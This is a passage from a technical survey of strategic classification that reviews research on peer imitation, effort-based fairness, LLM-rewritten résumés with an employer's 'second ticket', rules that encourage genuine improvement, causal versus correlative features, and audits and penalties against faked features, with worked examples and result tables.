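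More fundamentally, the method does not match the problem it is meant to solve. In Estornell and colleagues' model, both groups face the same threshold, and users can respond to it without knowing that fairness influenced it. Publishing the threshold while hiding which fairness constraint was used would not prevent that kind of reversal.

### Users who copy accepted peers

Individual fairness requires that similar people get the same decision. This gives users a new way to manipulate the outcome, because a rejected applicant can look for someone who was accepted and become similar to them. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model this as peer imitation in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*. Unlike in the standard best response, a user's move depends on which accepted people they can see, as well as on the rule and their own features.

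In the model, each user sees some of the accepted people nearby. The user picks one of them and moves to within a distance δ, choosing the peer and the position that give the greatest benefit after costs. Someone who sees no accepted peers stays put. During training, the platform simulates these moves, replacing 20% of the visible peers at random because it cannot know exactly whom each user sees. It then minimises

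classification loss after the moves + λ · disagreement between neighbours.

The second term is the average difference between the decision for a user who has moved and the decisions for people within δ of the user's new position.

The researchers used linear models on seven datasets to compare this method with standard training, which assumes independent best responses. When simulated users imitated their peers, the accuracy of the standard models typically fell by 2–4%. On synthetic payment data, the new method was 86.1% accurate and the standard one 75.9%. The share of similar pairs who got different decisions was 5.1% with the new method and 10.2% with the standard one. When half of the users imitated and half responded independently, these shares were 7.4% and 12.4%.

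As in most such tests, the simulated users' behaviour matched the assumptions built into the training method. Imitation also got more rejected users accepted than independent gaming did, which is odd, because a user who knows the rule and finds the best response could make any move an imitator makes. This may be because the formula for imitators forces them to move once they see an accepted peer, even if acceptance isn't worth the move.

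Nobody has yet checked whether applicants imitate this way. Such imitation is plausible where people know who succeeded but not why, as when job seekers copy the résumé of a friend who got hired. It is less plausible for loans, because applicants rarely see each other's files.

### Equal encouragement instead of equal decisions

A platform may care more about whom its rule encourages to do something useful than about whom it accepts. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025), an outside party, such as a regulator, specifies which feature changes are desirable. The platform then chooses a tolerance β and may use only scoring rules under which the two groups' desirable efforts differ by at most β.

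Users respond as in the model behind the Kenya field test, so the best effort on a single feature is its weight divided by its cost coefficient. With several features, whose weights form a vector w, the effort of someone in group g is

A_g⁻¹ Cᵀ Π_g w.

A_g represents the group's costs. C describes how work on one feature changes others, as when a degree leads to a better occupation. Π_g represents what group members can learn about the rule from each other's scores. If they can't learn anything about a feature's weight from their peers' records, they assume it is zero.

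The constraint can narrow the gap in effort between groups by discouraging both, including the group with the higher cost of effort. Suppose a training course has a weight of 0.6, and the cost of effort is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. Members of A then put in an effort of 0.6 and members of B 0.3. If the platform tolerates a difference of only 0.2, it has to cut the weight to 0.4, which lowers the efforts to 0.4 and 0.2. With more features, the platform may be able to shift weight to one that both groups find equally easy to improve.

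Efthymiou and colleagues proved upper limits on how much accuracy or welfare a platform gives up for a given tolerance. They also calculated the actual losses on American census data, treating education, occupation and type of employer as features worth improving. They split people by age, by country of origin and by education.

The education split had the lowest accuracy at tight tolerances, measured by squared error, and recovered most slowly as the tolerance grew. The education groups differ on the features that the regulator wants people to improve and that best predict income, so the constraint restricts the weights the platform needs most. The age and country splits recovered quickly. When the researchers also gave the groups unequal costs, those two splits lost accuracy as well, but mainly at the tightest tolerances.

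On Taiwanese credit data, the limits that accounted for the constraint's shape followed the calculated accuracy losses fairly closely. The more general limits on welfare losses hardly changed with β and were far too pessimistic. A platform would need good estimates of each group's costs and knowledge to use either kind of limit. The experiments calculated all the efforts from the formula, so they show the losses the constraint would cause if people behaved as the formula predicts.

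Making decisions equal across groups does not guarantee that the groups have equal incentives. Efthymiou and colleagues cite earlier work in which equalising acceptance rates or true positive rates widened the gap.

### Job applicants with unequal language models

A job applicant can have a language model rewrite a résumé in seconds for the cost of a subscription. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some applicants have a better model than others. In their setup, the employer scores each résumé with software it didn't design and interviews everyone above a threshold. The employer cannot tell who used a language model, or which one.

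This differs from the standard model in two ways. Rewriting takes almost no effort, so applicants do it even if they don't know the threshold. The result is also random, and sometimes worse than the original. Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants know which version scores higher and submit that one. They also assume a rewrite changes only style, such as wording and layout, not skills or experience.

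They first had eight language models rewrite 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in a different occupation. For a product manager's job at DoorDash, the better models raised the second group's scores to match those of the first group's original résumés. Weaker models made little difference on average. A second rewrite by the same model changed scores much less than the first.

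#### A second ticket from the employer

In the two-ticket scheme, the employer uses its own language model to rewrite every résumé it receives, scores both the submitted version and the rewrite, and counts the higher score. An applicant who has a poor model, or none, therefore still benefits from a good one.

Suppose an applicant's original résumé falls short of the threshold. A rewrite by a premium model would pass with probability 0.5, and one by a free model with probability 0.1, so access to the premium model is worth 40 percentage points. If the employer's model also succeeds half the time, the chances become

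1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 and 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55,

and the difference falls to 20 points. In general, the second ticket multiplies the difference by the probability that the employer's rewrite fails.

Cohen and colleagues assume an employer that sets the lowest threshold at which no unqualified applicant gets in. They proved that if the employer can keep this threshold under the scheme, the scheme never widens the gap between groups or lowers the acceptance rate of qualified people in either group. The employer can keep its threshold if its own model is no better than the best one that applicants use. A stronger model might push unqualified résumés above the threshold and force the employer to raise it.

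The employer could also repeat the rewriting and give each applicant n tickets. The influence of the applicant's own model then shrinks exponentially with n. But this proof requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the best applicants' model, while the guarantee about the threshold requires it to be no better. Both results apply only if the two models are equally good.

#### Results on real résumés

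The main test used 520 résumés from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers. The researchers counted applicants as qualified if their occupation matched the job. They randomly assigned each résumé either to a privileged group with GPT-4o, the model the employer also used, or to a group with a weaker model or none. The table shows the percentage of qualified applicants who passed the screening and the gap between the groups in percentage points.

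| Job and weaker group's model | Accepted, usual scheme | Accepted, two tickets | Gap, usual scheme | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| project manager, none | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| project manager, GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| designer, none | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| designer, GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

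The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no model. It barely changed the gap when that group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time and nearly as useful for this purpose as the paid model. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much worse free models are than paid ones, and that difference has changed several times since. Even with two tickets, the software rejected most qualified applicants because the employer was trying to avoid interviewing unqualified ones.

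This is the most concrete test of any remedy here because it used real rewrites. But the researchers assumed that everyone with access to a model would use it with the same simple prompt and submit the higher-scoring version. Real applicants can write better prompts, tailor a résumé to each job or invent qualifications. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites for invented facts.

The scoring software in the test compared the words in a résumé with those in the job description. Employers also increasingly use language models to judge applications, and these models may favour text that resembles their own. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* warns that this could give an advantage to applicants who happen to use the same system as the employer. A second ticket might also help with this problem, since it gives every applicant a version in the style of the employer's model,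 but Cohen and colleagues did not test it with a language model as the screener.

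## Rewarding real improvement and checking claims

The lender in the worked example can only adjust its threshold, and it assumes that nothing applicants do will make them more likely to repay. Many of the trade-offs so far depend on those two conditions. If some changes in features also improve the label, the platform can try to encourage them. If it can check what users report, it doesn't have to ignore every feature that is easy to fake.

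### When a rule can encourage useful effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers an evaluator who wants people to put effort into some actions and not others, but sees only the resulting features. In its main example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Cheating raises the test score, copying raises the homework score, and studying raises both.

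Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 points to a student's test score if they cheat, 3 points to their homework score if they copy, and 2 points to each if they study. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both scores count equally, a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points to the grade and a unit of studying adds 2, so the student studies. Any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds, with the rest on homework, leads the student to study, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either score.

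Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points. The student can replace a unit of study with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 units of copying, get the same scores, and have 0.2 units of effort left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make this student study.

The general condition also concerns substitution. Let α_ki be the amount that a unit of effort on action k contributes to feature i. For an action j that the evaluator wants to encourage, find the least effort on any mixture of actions that would do as much for every feature as one unit of j:

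κ = min Σ y_k, subject to Σ α_ki y_k ≥ α_ji for every feature i, with every y_k ≥ 0.

Since j can always replace itself, κ is at most 1. If κ is below 1, some substitute for j takes less effort, so no rule that rewards higher features can induce j. If κ equals 1, a standard result on linear programs guarantees that some linear rule weights the features so that no other action adds more to the score per unit of effort than j. The evaluator therefore never needs a more complicated rule, because when every linear rule fails to induce j, so does every other rule that rewards higher features.

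Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the result to mixtures of actions and give a fast algorithm for finding the weights. Whether an evaluator can encourage a mixture depends only on which actions are in it, not on their proportions or how much effort people can spend. A review site, for instance, might rank restaurants on both ratings and visits, because a restaurant can buy either separately but better food raises both.

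The evaluator must know how effort turns into features, and the model has only one kind of student. The theorem also requires that a person can always do better by raising some feature. A loan decision doesn't meet this condition, because an applicant who has reached the threshold gains nothing by raising a feature further.

### Two shifts in the data

A platform that only wants accuracy also has to know whether users' changes are real. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, divide features into causal ones, which affect the label, and correlative ones, which merely go along with something hidden that does. Paying off a debt leaves a borrower with more money for the next loan. Buying a place on a stranger's old account doesn't, although people with old accounts do tend to be reliable. If x_c′ stands for the causal features after a user has moved and u for the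 hidden causes, the new label is

y′ = h*(x_c′, u),

where h* is the true relationship, which the platform doesn't know.

The two kinds of feature shift the data differently. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.7 and applicants with scores as low as 0.5 can reach it. If they reach it by gaming, their labels stay the same, and only 60% of the people recorded at 0.7 will repay. Gaming therefore changes both the number of people at that score and the repayment rate there. If they reach it through real improvement, 70% of them will repay, just like people who started at 0.7, so only the number of people changes. For the repayment rate to stay the same, the causal features must also be independent of the hidden causes. When a model uses both kinds of feature, the data can shift in both ways at once.

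A rule trained on the assumption that users only game the system can be too strict. In one synthetic test, such a rule kept out unqualified users who would have become qualified by changing their features. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 89% for a rule that anticipated the new labels. A rule trained this way can also lead qualified users to change their features in ways that make them unqualified, as happened in another test, where its accuracy was 50%.

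Horowitz and Rosenfeld train a second model to predict each user's label after the user changes their features, and use its predictions in the strategic hinge loss. The platform then improves this second model with records from each round of deployment. It can also add a penalty that steers users towards combinations of features it has rarely seen, to learn how those combinations affect their labels.

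The table gives results on two real datasets. Welfare is the average value of the decision to users minus what they spent, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What training anticipates | Accuracy, card fraud | Welfare, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 66.7% | 0.25 | 75.4% |
| gaming only | 78.4% | −0.16 | 84.0% |
| gaming and new labels | 86.6% | −0.48 | 92.4% |
| the same, with exploration | 87.8% | −0.65 | 92.7% |

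In the spam test, one feature helped up to a point and then did harm. The gaming-trained rule pushed 7.2% of users past that point. Its expected accuracy was 91.2%, but this figure assumed that their old labels were still correct.

The welfare column shows that improving users' labels does not necessarily make them better off. On the fraud data, the most accurate method improved the labels of about 12% of users, but 60% of users spent effort changing their features, and on average they were much worse off than under the ordinary model. The exploration penalty reduced their welfare further, since it amounts to experimenting on users.

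The researchers simulated the moves and generated the labels from a function they had fitted themselves, so they knew which features were causal, which a real platform would have to work out. When the researchers deliberately misclassified some features, accuracy declined slowly, and even with every feature misclassified, it was no lower than with training for pure gaming.

### Learning without a list of causes

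*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that someone who moves to x′ acquires the same chance of a good label as the people who were already there, so it doesn't need to sort features into kinds. For the lender, this means every rise in score is genuine. A threshold of 0.5 would then be right 73% of the time and a threshold of 0.7 would be right 77%, each two percentage points more than under gaming.

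Improvement gives the lender a reason to be more lenient, because someone who started just below 0.5 and worked up to the threshold is now a good risk. It also gives the lender a reason to be stricter, because a higher threshold makes people improve more. In the worked example these effects cancel out, and 0.7 remains the best threshold.

According to the paper, the best threshold for a single score always lies between the ordinary threshold and the one for pure gaming. That can't be true without some further condition. If the chance of repaying rose from 51% at a score of 0.7 to 99% at 0.71, the lender would gain a lot by publishing a threshold of 0.71 instead of 0.7, whatever the threshold for pure gaming was.

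Preparing for gaming is the safer default for a platform that can't tell how labels will respond, provided that the chance of a good label depends on a weighted sum of the features and never falls as that sum rises. Under these assumptions, the best linear rule for pure gaming is at least as accurate as the best rule that ignores responses.

The tests used four real datasets and a synthetic one, with simulated moves and labels. On American income data, an ordinary model misclassified 40.6% of people after they responded, a gaming-trained model 19.5%, and the new method 6.4%. The gaming-trained model did slightly better than the new method on one dataset, but on law school records its error was 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary model. The theorem doesn't rule out such a result, because it compares only the best possible rules, which training may not find.

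The assumption about labels is very generous to users because it takes every correlation to be causal. Under it, parents who bought a hundred books to impress an admissions office would give their child the same prospects as a child who grew up in a house full of books. A platform that can't separate causes from correlations still has that problem after making this assumption.

### Making cheating too short a step

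In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, users choose between doing nothing, manipulating and improving. Manipulating and improving both add a random amount to the user's score. Improving costs more but tends to add more, and it always makes an unqualified user qualified.

In the simulations, scores run from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to the score. Improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for someone unqualified. These figures imply that an unqualified applicant less than about 0.12 short of the threshold will manipulate, because that will almost certainly be enough. One who is between 0.12 and 0.71 short will improve, and anyone further away will give up.

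A platform that anticipates how people will respond can raise its threshold so that manipulation no longer gets unqualified people over it. For certain score distributions, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh proved that such a platform sets a higher threshold than one that ignores these responses. Fewer unqualified people then get in through manipulation, and more people improve, if improvement is easy enough for anyone to choose it. But more qualified people have to manipulate to get in, which adds to the social burden.

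This seems to conflict with the college model of Xie and colleagues, in which giving more weight to successful study lowers the threshold. The difference comes from how cheating changes a score. In the college model, a cheat gets the score of a typical qualified applicant, so a very high threshold does more harm to those who study than to those who cheat. Here, a cheat can gain only a limited number of points, so a higher threshold can put acceptance out of reach. Hiring someone to sit an exam is closer to the first case, and renting an old credit account is closer to the second.

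The simulations used real distributions of American credit scores. When most of a group was unqualified, the lender that anticipated how people would respond set a lower threshold than the one that didn't, and still led more unqualified people to improve. That goes against the theorem's prediction about thresholds, though the simulations did not meet all its conditions.

The size of these effects is doubtful. The researchers based their figures on reports that genuine steps, such as repaying on time, add 45 to 85 points to a credit score and that manipulation adds 7 to 45. On the usual American scale of 300 to 850, 45 points is about 8% of the range. The simulations treated it as 45%, so simulated applicants can raise their scores much more than real ones can.

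#### What fairness constraints do to the incentive

A platform often satisfies a fairness constraint by raising the threshold for an advantaged group and lowering it for a disadvantaged one. In this model, that can increase improvement in the advantaged group and reduce it in the disadvantaged group, because some disadvantaged applicants no longer need to do anything and others are now close enough to the threshold to reach it by cheating.

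The simulations showed this for Black and white borrowers, even though both groups faced the same costs and got the same results from their efforts. When the lender ignored responses, requiring equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates left fewer Black borrowers qualified after everyone responded than imposing no constraint. A lender that anticipated responses lowered the threshold for Black borrowers only slightly to equalise acceptance rates, because it expected some of them to improve. More Black borrowers ended up qualified under that policy.

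Less improvement isn't always bad for applicants. A qualified applicant who gets a loan without spending anything benefits from the lower threshold. The people harmed are those who would have become able to repay a loan but instead take on one they can't repay.

### Putting a price on faking

Encouraging improvement through the rule alone fails when faking is too cheap. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give the platform a second tool, an audit. For each feature that users can fake, the platform sets a probability p of detecting a fake. It also sets the penalty for being caught. Let Δ be the difference between being accepted and being caught. An applicant who is g points short then faces an expected price for faking feature j of

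g · c_j/w_j + p_jΔ,

where c_j is the cost of faking one unit of the feature and w_j is its weight in the score.

For the applicant in the example, who is one point short, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. The table shows how much utility the applicant would give up with each way of closing the gap.

| Detection rate | Misstating assets | Inflating income | Earning the credential | What the applicant does |
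|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | misstates assets |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | misstates assets |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | earns the credential |

The applicant's abilities and costs are the same in every row, so whether a feature is easy to game depends partly on the institution that uses it. A lender and a college could apply the same rule to the same people, and one could see faking while the other sees improvement.

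This lender needs a detection rate of less than 40%, because misstating assets stops being worthwhile at 20% and inflating income at 15%. But it has to check both, because if it checked only assets, the applicant would inflate the income figure for 0.3. This makes it hard to divide a fixed number of inspections among many features when different people can fake different combinations of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, although it becomes tractable if the platform aims only to deter faking and can pay for each extra inspection.

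Audits lead to improvement only if people can afford to improve. If every honest route cost more than 1, the applicant would still fake at detection rates below 40% and would give up at higher rates.

Checking is most valuable when raising the threshold can't help. Suppose 40% of applicants hold a genuine certificate and will repay, while the rest won't repay but can forge the certificate for 0.5. The lender gains 1 on a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one. It can't ask for more than the certificate, so it does best to make no loans. If Δ is 2, a detection rate of 25% stops the forgery. The lender can then keep the certificate in the score and earn 0.4 per applicant before paying for the checks.

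Stopping users from faking a feature helps less if faking it partly improves the label. In a simulated population, the benefit of auditing shrank to zero as faking made more users qualified.

### When more checking does harm

Audits sometimes flag honest people. In a simpler version of the model, an audit that catches a fake with probability p wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability αp. A flagged applicant loses the loan and pays the penalty, so applying is worth 1 − αpΔ to a qualified applicant.

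The table shows the results of the model's formulas for a population in which half of applicants are qualified and the others can fake for 0.2. The values of α (0.22) and Δ (6) match those in one of the paper's simulations.

| Detection rate | Unqualified people fake? | Honest applicants flagged | Accuracy | Value of applying if qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | yes | 2.2% | 53.9% | 0.87 |
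| 0.14 | no | 3.1% | 98.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | no | 11.0% | 94.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | no | none apply | 50.0% | −0.06 |

Accuracy jumps when detection reaches about 13%, just high enough to deter faking. Beyond that, extra checks only add wrongful accusations, because everyone who would fake is already deterred. Above about 76%, qualified people stop applying because the risk of being accused outweighs the benefit of the loan.

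The jump is so sharp because everyone in this population loses the same amount by being caught faking. When people differ in how much they lose, those with the least to lose are the last to stop. Pursuing them may leave the platform worse off, so some faking can remain even under the best audit policy.

### Frequent checks or harsh penalties

Applicants respond only to pΔ, the probability of a check times the size of the penalty, so a platform can deter them equally well with frequent checks and a mild penalty or with rare checks and a harsh one. A firm prefers rare checks because they cost less and wrongly exclude fewer good customers. If the firm bears none of the harm that a penalty does to innocent people, it will choose the harshest penalty the law allows.

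A social planner, who counts everyone's welfare, also counts that harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that it grows faster than the penalty, for instance as κΔ²/2 for each person wrongly flagged, where κ sets how much harm counts. If q is the share of applicants who are qualified and c is the cost of detection, the planner's best choice is

Δ = √(2(qα + c)/(κqα)).

The two choices below use parameter values from another of their simulations (q = 0.5, α = 0.16, c = 0.12, κ = 0.22), an upper limit of 8 on Δ, and a pΔ of 0.85 to deter faking.

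| | Firm | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between acceptance and being caught | 8 | 4.8 |
| Detection rate | 11% | 18% |
| Honest applicants flagged | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Harm to each person flagged | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Harm averaged over all applicants | 0.060 | 0.036 |

The planner's policy leads to more false accusations but does much less damage to each honest person accused. The formula for the penalty doesn't depend on how profitable faking is, so if faking becomes more profitable, the planner should check more often and keep the penalty the same.

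These results come from theory and simulation, and no lender has tested them. The model assumes that applicants know the detection rates and penalties, and that the chance of detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they fake them. If small fakes were harder to spot, applicants might spread a lie over several features.

The only harm to honest applicants that the model includes is being wrongly flagged. It leaves out the time they spend collecting documents and waiting for a decision, and it gives them no way to appeal. These burdens may also be greater for some applicants than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite earlier research on unequal audit risk between groups and on the harm caused by errors in automated benefits systems, but in their simple model every honest applicant is equally likely to be falsely accused.
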